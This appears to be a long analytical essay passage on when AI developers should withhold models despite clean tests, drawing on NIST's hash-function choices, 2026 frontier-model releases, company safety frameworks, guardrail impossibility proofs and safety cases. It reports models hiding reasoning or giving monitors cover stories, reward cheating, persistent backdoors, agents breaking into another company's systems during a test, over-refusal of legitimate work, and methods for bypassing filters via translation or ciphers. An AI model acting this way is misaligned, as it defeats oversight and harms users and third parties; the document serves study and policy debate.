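Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale in April 2026 because of a danger it had observed, which makes the decision a weaker case of nervousness than it appears. In tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and wrote working attacks on them without human help. Anthropic therefore gave it to a limited group of partners, called Project Glasswing, to find and repair flaws before attackers could exploit them. The group had twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic extended access to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software.

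Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether the model passed the threshold for helping novices make known chemical or biological weapons, so it applied filters similar to those on Opus 4. It concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that the model could not yet dramatically speed up AI research. Late in the evaluation, Anthropic discovered oversights that might have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and overestimate how reliably people could monitor the model by reading its reasoning. It was not confident that it had found all such problems.

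Anthropic nevertheless judged that catastrophic risks remained low. Its staff had been using an early version of the model since 24 February, after a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, the first time the company had required such a review before internal use. Anthropic used the model internally despite specific doubts about it, but withheld it from the public because of an ability it had observed. It said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to restrict the release.

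A public model of the same class, Fable 5, followed on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that it had safeguards against hacking infrastructure and against questions about sensitive biology. Anthropic released Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to the organizations that already had Mythos Preview. The US government then became involved, and Mythos 5 was unavailable for a time. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company restored access for a set of US organizations after the government approved it and lifted export controls.

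On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level, the one above High. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In response, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

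By 1 September OpenAI had confirmed the suspicion. Astra had broken out of a well-protected browser and taken full control of a hardened operating system. Two days later OpenAI released it to the public, at first limiting the most advanced cybersecurity functions to selected testers (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The company had paused work while it was unsure of the danger. It released the model after confirming the danger because it had concluded that the new protections sufficiently reduced the risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. More than one attempt in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, so OpenAI was relying on its filters and monitoring to stop many of those.

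OpenAI settled its question about Astra's ability in 25 days, partly because Astra produced working attacks. If Astra had produced none, OpenAI would still have had some of its original doubt.

### The burden of proof in company frameworks and the EU code

A rule can require evidence of danger before a developer must stop, or evidence of safety before it may proceed. The choice matters most when tests are inconclusive. Anthropic's 2025 policy took the second approach, requiring stronger safeguards unless the company had shown that a model was well below the threshold. Without that evidence, Anthropic could still release the model once the safeguards were in place.

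Anthropic replaced that system in February 2026. It must still state whether a model has crossed a threshold, but crossing one no longer determines the level of safeguards. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports in which it argues how large the overall risk is, and it must explain how any significantly more capable model changes that analysis. Its stated aim is for its models to do the world more good than harm, which is close to the expected-cost rule for hash functions. This approach suits uncertain cases better than a yes-or-no threshold, but it is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic also admits that its judgements of ability increasingly rest on subjective impressions, because its newest models get nearly everything right on many of its clearest tests.

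Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently" minimize the risk. For a Critical model, it must also have such safeguards during development. Read literally, these rules apply only when there is evidence that a model has reached a threshold. In practice, OpenAI has treated ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and, for a few weeks, Astra as having reached one when it could not rule this out. OpenAI then needs evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, but how much is unclear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, objects that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

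The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and uses tests meant to give warning before a model reaches one. If a model reaches a level at which people could misuse it to cause severe harm, the developers must write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. General release must wait until an internal governance body accepts the argument.

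The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, most explicitly places the burden of proof on those who claim a model is safe. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed. They agree to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must first reduce the risks, for instance by restricting or withdrawing the model.

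That determination has to include a safety margin. Developers must allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that missed some of what the model can do, and people getting around the safeguards. Suppose a developer considers a score of 50% on a test of laboratory skills unacceptable. If better prompting might add ten points and new tools another five, the developer should treat a score of 35% as reaching the limit. The code leaves the size of the margin to the developer, who has no measure comparable to a cipher's round count on which to base it.

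| Rules | What calls for stronger safeguards | What the developer needs in order to proceed | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | A model at a threshold, or not shown to be well below it | The next level of safeguards | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, 2026 | The company's assessment of overall risk | A published argument about the risk | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | A model that reaches High or Critical | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk | OpenAI's leadership, with board oversight |
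| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A model at a critical capability level | An accepted safety case | A governance body in the company |
| EU code | A systemic risk that is not acceptable with a safety margin | A determination that the risk is acceptable | The developer, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office |

All of these rules require some evidence of safety for a model the developer considers dangerous. They differ more on models that might be dangerous. Anthropic's old policy and the EU code count uncertainty against the model, while OpenAI's framework leaves that choice to the company. None of the rules sets a maximum acceptable probability of serious failure, so two developers could reach opposite decisions from the same test results without breaking their rules. The 2010 SHA-3 panel had the same freedom, but it was choosing among other people's designs, whereas AI developers mostly judge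 their own.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act now requires large developers to publish a safety framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) issued a separate document explaining how its practices match that law and the EU code, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

### Doubts inside the companies

In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios news article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that models far more powerful than the public ones had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

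Some of these doubts concerned how models are trained and monitored. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, teaches models to solve problems, but more capable models also get better at earning the reward by cheating. Researchers have long checked models by reading the reasoning they write out, but Mills's sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hid that reasoning or produced a cover story for the people monitoring them. If this is right, a method that testers use to interpret clean test results is becoming less reliable as the models become more dangerous.

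OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

Anthropic's point about internal models matters because some employees were debating whether to reserve the strongest models for internal use. Companies already do this to some extent. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an unreleased model that Anthropic used heavily for coding and generating data in August and had no plans to sell, though the company called it a routine exploratory version. Withholding a model prevents customers from misusing it, but the model could still act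 harmfully inside the company or during a test. That summer, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The sources were anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a small minority, but some people have said similar things under their own names. Mills quotes a September post by Anthropic's head of alignment that the speed of development "is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Marks, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Anyone could read the attacks on Shabal and Luffa that had worried NIST, but outsiders cannot examine the internal tests behind these fears about AI.

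Both companies have recently allowed some outside review. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to an employee's. It compared the six to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access.

In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four organizations will assess its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The arrangements include a secure workspace on OpenAI's premises and rules for talking with employees, resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. The assessors publish their own findings within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential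 information and ask them to delay publication.

If independent evaluators could inspect a model's training and internal use, they could check an employee's private worry about it. Their access could also make a test that finds no problems more informative, because they would have more ways to find one than evaluators who can only send the model prompts. The companies still make the release decisions.

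### What the safeguards and delays cost

OpenAI has published the clearest figure for how much computation monitoring adds. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it estimated that its new monitoring of models during training and testing adds about 20% to the computation being monitored, though the proportion varies a great deal between tasks.

Anthropic described the extra computation required by the filters on Opus 4 only as "moderate". Sharma and colleagues had found that an earlier version increased computation by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. The redesigned filters of January 2026 refuse about 0.05%. These averages understate the inconvenience to people such as virologists, whose legitimate questions look much more suspicious than most.

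Cybersecurity workers have the same problem. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than the company ultimately wanted, and would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. It did not say how often. Customers had also complained about Anthropic's models. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic's updates to Fable and Mythos at the beginning of September addressed criticisms of cost, data sharing and a model that refused legitimate requests too readily.

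Delays have so far lasted weeks or months. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It released Astra 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level, though preparing the launch would have taken some of that time anyway. Fable 5 was released to the public about two months after the restricted release of Mythos Preview.

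The wait for Mythos may have greatly harmed software security. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by the beginning of June, roughly 50 initial partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, or about 200 each. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organizations. If each of them could have found as many, about 30,000 flaws stayed undiscovered for two months longer than necessary. This is probably an overestimate, since the first partners look after some of the world's most widely used software. A general release in April would also have given attackers the tool at the same time as defenders, before the flaws were repaired.

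The business that careful developers lose to less careful ones is harder to measure. In early 2026 Anthropic refused the US Defense Department on safety grounds, and the department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) concluded that if one company refuses, another is likely to step in. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement allowed broad military use. If a refusal only moves a customer to a similar model with weaker safeguards, the careful company may lose a contract without making anyone safer.

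The two companies' positions reversed in August. OpenAI slowed down over Astra, while Anthropic maintained that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI showed little sign of lasting damage, since within a month it had released the most capable model it had ever made widely available. But one short delay is weak evidence of how much a year's delay would harm a company. Marks said that fear of "less responsible" competitors was one reason companies keep building despite their own concerns, and each company can make that claim about the others.

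### The case against holding models back

GPT-2 is an early example of caution that turned out to be unnecessary. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of this text generator for fear of misuse, and released the model in stages until November. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi calls GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but considers the concern reasonable at the time, because OpenAI did not know what the model could do. He contrasts that general precaution with the specific, demonstrated danger of Mythos Preview. The case for holding back GPT-2 was weak by the conditions that describe NIST's refusals, since OpenAI could imagine harms but had little evidence that the model would cause them.

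Anthropic went from finding no safeguards sufficient for Mythos to selling a public version, Fable 5, in about two months. Fable 5 had new safeguards, and software makers had used the interval to repair flaws. The quick change is therefore a better argument for keeping restrictions on release short than for never imposing them.

In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), the investor Mark Pincus, who has stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation and complained that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Other investors and executives also wanted rules instead of case-by-case government discretion, but Siméon Campos, who founded an AI company, pointed out that laboratories could train their models to do well on whatever benchmark the rules use. NIST relied on discretion too, and the tests for AI systems are less settled than those for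 hash functions.

The most developed criticism concerns where society should put its effort. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that advanced AI will transform society and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of change will depend mainly on how fast people and organizations adapt. They think many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics wrongly believe that the technology alone will determine the outcome, which leads the critics to concentrate on slowing it down. They favour a broad set of defences in which making models behave well is only one part, and they call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected.

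They acknowledge that slowing down can provide valuable time, but object to treating preservation of the status quo as a goal in itself. They cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. In such cases the status quo also harms people, and a decision-maker who looks only at the dangers of the new system will overlook those harms. An evaluator considering a release should therefore ask what people will use, or go without, if the system is not released.

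If highly capable models remain widely available, as Kapoor and colleagues expect, that also limits what refusing to release any one model can achieve. If another developer will sell something similar within a year, holding a model back gains at most a year. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how people use it. Project Glasswing used it to find flaws so that later attackers would find fewer, whatever model they had. This is the kind of resilience Kapoor and colleagues want, and Anthropic created the opportunity for it by restricting a release.

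Resilience also has limits, because a country may need years to build up its defences against an engineered disease, whereas software makers can repair flaws in weeks. Kapoor and colleagues also dispute how close AI is to automating AI research, one of the dangers that Anthropic's policy covers. They see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended work, and report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. By then, an unreleased Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years, but they could reply that a proof is the kind of result that others can check. Their evidence is a reason to worry less about automated research for now. It doesn't weaken the finding that Astra can break into well-protected computers, because OpenAI had working attacks as evidence for that.

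## Whether the criterion carries over to AI

NIST refused hash functions that nobody had broken. An argument for treating some AI systems in the same way needs five premises:

1. A search that finds no failure leaves a substantial chance that there is one.
2. Evaluators can have specific doubts about a system that has not failed, and may be unable to settle them before the decision.
3. The expected loss from releasing the system exceeds the value that people would forgo without it.
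4. People have something acceptable to use instead.
5. Someone independent of the developer can refuse.

Together they make it reasonable to refuse a system, or at least its risky part, despite a clean record. The first two are fairly easy to defend for AI. The other three hold for only some harms and some developers.

### What remains after a clean search

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute has found universal bypasses in every system it has tested, although its experts now need more time to find them in some models. An evaluator should therefore start with a high probability that a bypass exists and lower it substantially only if a very good search finds none.

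Tests can also miss failures on kinds of input they don't cover. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, gave 75 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, in English and in machine translation into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but gave 35 in 375 attempts (9.3%) in the other languages. By the rule of three, the English result puts an upper bound of about 4% on the failure rate, but only for English requests like those tested. Another AI model labelled the answers and no native speaker checked them, so the percentages are rough, but failures appeared in all five languages.

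Gaikwad compares this with an episode in cryptography. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud and traced almost all of it to faulty software, careless installation and human procedures. Academic evaluators had been studying the mathematics, which was hardly ever the cause.

One can object to this premise that if every clean search leaves some doubt, an evaluator can refuse everything. Böhme (2024) writes in *Guarantees in Software Security* that a tool's failure to detect a flaw has "absolutely no bearing" on whether one exists, but by the odds formula, that is true only of flaws the tool could not have found.

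Searches that are capable of finding attacks do reveal differences between AI systems. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to make each of four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal bypass costing less than about $14,000. Reporting the cost below which no bypass was found is much more informative than reporting only that no attacks were found.

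### Doubts that someone can name

NIST's cryptographers could point to a symmetry or a distinguisher, and AI evaluators can sometimes be as specific. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, in Qwen2.5 models of five sizes. When the trainer knew the trigger, 128 to 256 training examples removed the behaviour. General safety training without knowledge of the trigger left it in place at four of the five sizes. If a developer has used general safety training to deal with possible hidden behaviours, an evaluator therefore has a specific reason to doubt that they are gone.

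*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for turning unease into a doubt of this kind. Whoever has to approve a system writes down any feeling that the case for its safety is inadequate. This prompts a search for the cause, such as an unexamined assumption or an awkward fact that somebody smoothed over. If the unease remains after the search, it becomes a formal objection; otherwise it is recorded as resolved. This is the closest counterpart in AI to what NIST did in 2010, but it is very new. Barrett and colleagues have tried their method on only two examples, and nobody has yet taken the tests of understanding they devised for decision-makers.

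A sceptic can object that doubts about AI are too easy to raise, because nobody can fully explain how a large model arrives at its answers. Counting only doubts that rest on evidence other people can check, as NIST's practice suggests, would partly address this objection. Evaluators should also say what would remove the doubt. Gaikwad does this for his claim that English-language tests systematically miss harms. He would give it up if, for instance, the missed harms turned out to be randomly distributed across languages and countries.

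### Loss, repair and withdrawal

Most failures of AI systems do little harm, and developers can limit that harm in ways NIST could not. A hash standard ends up in many products that nobody can recall, which is why some people will still be using SHA-1 in 2030. A developer can offer a new model to one customer in a hundred, watch what happens, change a filter overnight and withdraw the model if necessary. These steps reduce the possible harm and produce evidence about real use that testers could not have collected before release. If people can detect a harm quickly and repair it, doubt about a system's safety is usually a reason to release it slowly rather than withhold it.

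This reasoning fails when the harm is irreversible. Withdrawing a model cannot undo an epidemic that it helped someone start. The reasoning also fails when other people have copies of the model's weights, because the developer can no longer monitor, patch or withdraw those copies. This makes a model with public weights as hard to recall as a hash standard. People who have copies can also train the safeguards away. Canale cites a study in which ten harmful training examples removed the guardrails of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

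Repair also depends on somebody reporting the failure. In late 2023, other researchers measured a 79% bypass rate on GPT-4 by using less common languages. Gaikwad found a rate of 9.3% on a different model, which he takes as a sign that developers have learned a good deal from reported incidents. But AI incident databases draw mostly on English-language news. Faster patching will not help the people a model harms if they cannot reach a reporter or the developer.

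A repair can also create new doubts. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many companies build products on someone else's models, which the owner may update without notice. After an update, a company's earlier tests apply to a model its customers no longer use.

### Fallbacks

In 2010 people could keep using SHA-2 while NIST chose among the five finalists. A developer that holds back a new AI model can usually keep offering the previous one, or release the new one without certain functions. But the previous model has flaws too, and customers may turn to a competitor with weaker safeguards.

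Under the expected-cost rule, only the difference in risk between the new model and the fallback counts, so the source of the danger matters. Suppose the new model can plan a laboratory procedure from start to finish and its predecessor could not. The predecessor is then a good fallback even if its safeguards are easy to bypass, because people gain little by bypassing them. If both models can plan the procedure and the doubt is about the safeguards, going back to the predecessor may increase the risk, since its safeguards may be easier to defeat.

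### Who can refuse

NIST's panel had no product to sell, whereas AI developers lose revenue when they hold back their own systems. Rivest's team did withdraw MD6 because of its own doubts, but it gave up only a place in a competition.

Outsiders who test AI systems also face obstacles that cryptanalysts did not, since anyone could download Shabal and attack it. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) reports that the terms of service of many prominent AI products forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and that some researchers have had to remove parts of their findings. An independent judge without access would know too little to refuse a system sensibly. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI have much better access, but they cannot stop a release.

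Customers can refuse a model without anyone's permission. In one example from Barrett and colleagues, an imaginary robotics company is deciding whether to let an AI agent write software for robots that work alongside people. The company could decline, but to decide well it would need the model developer's own argument that the model is safe. Barrett and colleagues found that developers of leading models do not currently supply one for customers to build on. Governments can also refuse, if the law allows it. For most releases, though, nobody outside the developer has both the knowledge and the power, so the fifth premise is usually false. A doubt can still be sound when nobody can act on it, but a legislature or regulator would have to give someone the authority to do so.

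### Where the comparison with hash functions breaks down

The specification of SHA-256 fits on a few pages and never changes. If someone publishes two messages with the same digest, any computer can confirm the collision instantly. Liu and colleagues think cryptanalysis suits AI better than any other science, because its security models are complete and an attack either works or fails.

Fluri and colleagues give two examples from their benchmark. Claude Mythos 5 recovered the key of an encryption scheme called KINDI, which exposed an apparently unreported error in the scheme's published security proof. Mythos 5 and another model, Sonnet 5, independently found the same way to recover the full key of a second scheme, SpoC. Experts had missed both attacks for years, but once the attacks were found, nobody had to debate whether they counted. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) concludes that cryptographers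 must keep reassessing confidence that rests on years of analysis, and with a clear definition of a break, they at least know when to change their minds.

A language model is very large, its developer changes it often, and no specification covers everything users may ask of it. Lee and colleagues add that developers discover a model's abilities after training instead of designing them. Developers often have to judge a model by comparing it with an existing system, because there is no agreed set of right answers.

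Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that there is no formal definition of a harmful output. Researchers usually use another language model to judge outputs, and that model can make mistakes or be successfully attacked itself. It can also be unclear what counts as an attack. A user who asks a model to repeat a harmful sentence gets a harmful output without revealing a new weakness. Cryptographers similarly disagreed about whether distinguishers counted as attacks, but they all accepted that a collision was a break.

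Evaluators can reduce this difference by asking a narrower question. Rando and colleagues report that some researchers think certain outputs, such as instructions for explosives, may be relatively easy to prevent because a model should not give them in any context. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can split such a request into innocent-looking questions. Hall and colleagues point out that computer security has no general certificate of "secure enough" either. Security engineers state which threats a system should withstand and which it may not, and treat that statement as part of the specification. Hall and colleagues recommend the same for AI.

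Some of the contrast is between an algorithm and a product. Böhme describes a programming error in the most widely used implementation of SHA-3 that let an attacker compute preimages and even run code on the victim's machine. The algorithm itself, which NIST had chosen with great care, was not at fault. A deployed AI system includes software, tools and users, so we should expect it to fail in as many ways as that implementation could, and in others too.

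Cryptographers can also add a lot of security with little extra work. Schneier, in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, explains that adding one bit to a key slightly increases the defender's work and doubles the attacker's, whereas in computer security as a whole the advantage can pass from defender to attacker overnight. Extra rounds in a hash function often have a similarly steep effect. No known setting does the same for an AI model. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. One computation-heavy attack took about 20 times as much work on the largest model as on the smallest. A simpler attack took only 2.8 times as much, and still succeeded 94% of the time on the largest model, compared with 99% on the smallest.

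Other settings have similar limits. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation before answering does more to help a model resist attacks if earlier training has hardened the model. Canale measured how much training developers need to correct different faults as models grow. The amount hardly changed with size for false answers, but rose almost in proportion to size for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The sycophancy estimate was too uncertain to show whether growth makes the problem easier or harder. One setting would therefore have to be strong enough for several faults that respond differently to it.

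NIST could have asked Skein's designers for more rounds if it had become worried. An evaluator who has doubts about an AI model can ask for more training or another filter, but cannot calculate how much either will help. Blue Midnight Wish had the same drawback, and NIST counted it as a weakness. By that standard, evaluators have more reason to be nervous about AI systems than about most hash functions.

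Studying a hash function does not change it, and every published attack on Keccak improved the evidence about it. An AI model, however, may recognise a test, and its developer may train it, deliberately or by accident, towards whatever the test measures. Publishing a set of test questions can therefore make the next clean result less informative. Hall and colleagues note that disclosing a measure can make it easier to game, and they see no good parallel in computer security.

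### NIST's proof about guardrails

On 9 June 2026 NIST announced that one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, had proved that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules, filters and monitors that developers use to try to keep a model from producing forbidden content. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth.

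Vassilev starts with an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A fixed policy forbids some prompts. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by putting a harmless request in front of it. A checker accepts a statement about these prompts only if it comes with a valid proof.

For a large number *n*, the statement "no program of *n* bits or fewer prints prompt *x*" is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because only finitely many programs are that short. If the checker could verify the statement for even one of them, someone could write a program that goes through all prompts and all proofs until the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some prompt, and then prints that prompt. The program needs to contain little more than the number *n*, which takes about 20 bits to write down when *n* is a million.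 It would therefore be much shorter than *n* bits, yet print a prompt that no program of *n* bits or fewer can print. This contradiction means that the checker can never verify the statement, even when it is true.

Vassilev infers that, whatever the policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it. A second theorem extends the result to real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. Neither theorem provides a method for finding such prompts, or an estimate of how rare they are or how much effort it would take to find one.

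Getting from the theorem to a successful attack requires further assumptions about what the filter must let through and how much computation it can do. The statement that the checker cannot verify is about the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without determining that length. A filter that blocked everything would let no attack through, though it would be useless. If prompts have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so a table with the right decision for each one would be a perfect filter, though an impossibly large one.

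*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) states such assumptions. Its main theorem assumes that the filter accepts nearly all innocent prompts, that it runs much faster than the model it protects, and that time-lock puzzles exist. These cryptographic puzzles, which Rivest and others introduced in 1996, hide a message that anyone can recover, but only after a set amount of computation. An attacker hides a harmful instruction in such a puzzle and makes the prompt look like an innocent one. Only the model has time to solve the puzzle, so the filter cannot tell harmful prompts from innocent ones.

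Ball and colleagues show that this works for some models. They built these models for the proof and admit that their behavior is contrived, so the theorem does not establish that any particular commercial system is vulnerable. It does identify a specific weakness to look for, namely anything that a model can decode but its filter cannot.

NIST's practical advice is better supported than its proof, since AISI has broken every system it tested. Vassilev recommends that developers keep red teams searching for new attacks, keep updating their guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks too expensive for attackers to find. FAR.AI's estimate of $14,000 is a rough measure of that cost, and it suggests that a well-funded group can still afford to find attacks on even the best-protected models.

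This advice makes one use of the nervous criterion obsolete. If every guardrail can fail, an unknown bypass is possible in every AI system, so that possibility alone cannot justify refusing only some of them. Evaluators have to ask who has the resources to carry out an attack, how soon the developer would notice and how much harm it would do in the meantime. But monitoring works only for failures that somebody sees in time and can repair. For other failures, and for models whose weights are public, the decision before release matters most, and a specific unresolved doubt is still a reason to refuse.

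### Safety cases

Google DeepMind's framework requires a safety case, a kind of structured argument that Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted in 1965 and many other industries later took up. Lee and colleagues write that a safety case usually consists of claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. For example, a developer might claim that a model gives novices no significant help in making a nerve agent. The evidence could be a safe laboratory exercise in which novices with the model did no better than novices without it, and the argument would have to explain why the exercise resembles the real task. An evaluator can then say exactly which step they doubt.

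Requiring a safety case is in principle stricter than the nervous criterion, under which a system passes unless an evaluator can name a doubt. In practice the two can be nearly equivalent. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes safety cases for advanced AI because they mostly treat a system as safe if its developer tested it before release and found no problem. The paper says no other safety-critical industry would accept this. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and tests such as firing birds into them are only part of the evidence.

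A clean test result should not be the whole argument for safety. But nobody understands why a particular kind of training makes a model refuse as well as engineers understand why a particular blade survives a bird strike. Most design decisions in AI therefore still need a test to show that they worked. The most useful exceptions are decisions that remove an ability altogether. For example, keeping the relevant biology out of the training data gives a reason to expect safety that does not depend on the model refusing.

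Safety cases can also become a formality, which safety engineers call "paper safety". The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that developers would do better to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks from the start of development. Barrett and colleagues are more worried about arguments that are coherent only because someone left out inconvenient facts, and about documents that an AI system wrote and no person really understands. A good safety case therefore needs nervous readers, like those at NIST who read Fugue's security proof.

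### One clean record, two decisions

Suppose a company has built an assistant that would be worth $500 million a year more to its users than the one they have now. Testers gave it 3,000 ordinary tasks, and it never claimed to have finished one that it had not. A red team spent several weeks trying to get its help in making a dangerous virus and failed. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

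False reports of success are a minor harm that could be common. Nobody has seen the assistant make one, so the first condition of the nervous criterion holds. The second also holds, because all the test tasks were in English and a fifth of the real tasks will be in other languages. But the third condition fails, because the company can settle the doubt quickly. It expects 100 million tasks a year, so a trial with 1% of its customers would cover about 19,000 tasks in a week, nearly 4,000 of them in other languages. If the assistant made false reports in 5% of those, the trial would produce almost 200 for the company to find. Even if the company skipped the trial and that rate lasted all year, the assistant would make a million false reports in other languages. At $5 each, they would cost $5 million, a hundredth of what the assistant is worth. The company should release it, preferably after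 the trial.

All three conditions do hold for the virus. The red team found no bypass, but it noticed that the assistant can follow instructions in a cipher that the company's much smaller filter cannot read. Nobody has turned this into a working attack, just as nobody had exploited CubeHash's symmetries. The team needs six months to find out whether anyone could, but the launch is in two weeks. Monitoring after the launch would not be a safe way to find out, because the filter would miss the messages and the first sign of failure might be an outbreak.

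Whether to refuse still depends on the expected loss. Suppose the team initially put the chance that a bypass exists at one in three, and its search had an even chance of finding one if it existed. After the search finds nothing, the chance is 20%. Suppose also that, if a bypass exists, the chance that somebody uses it within a year to cause an epidemic costing $1 trillion is one in 1,000. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $200 million.

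Withholding the assistant entirely would give up $500 million to avoid that expected loss, which is too much. But the company also has a version trained without advanced biology, which is worth only $30 million a year less and, we assume, carries almost none of the danger. The company should release that version. It can also announce what would change its decision. Suppose a second search, with a 90% chance of finding any bypass the first missed, found nothing. The chance of a bypass would then fall to about 2.4% and the expected loss to about $24 million, so the full version would be worth releasing.

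Publishing the full version's weights would be much riskier, because users could train its refusals away. A bypass would then be certain and the expected loss would be $1 billion, so the company should not publish them even if that meant giving up the entire $500 million.

These answers depend heavily on the one chance in 1,000, which nobody can measure. If it were one in 10,000, the expected loss from the full version would be $20 million, and the company should include the biology from the start. An evaluator who thinks the two figures equally likely should average them, which gives an expected loss of $110 million, and should still leave the biology out.
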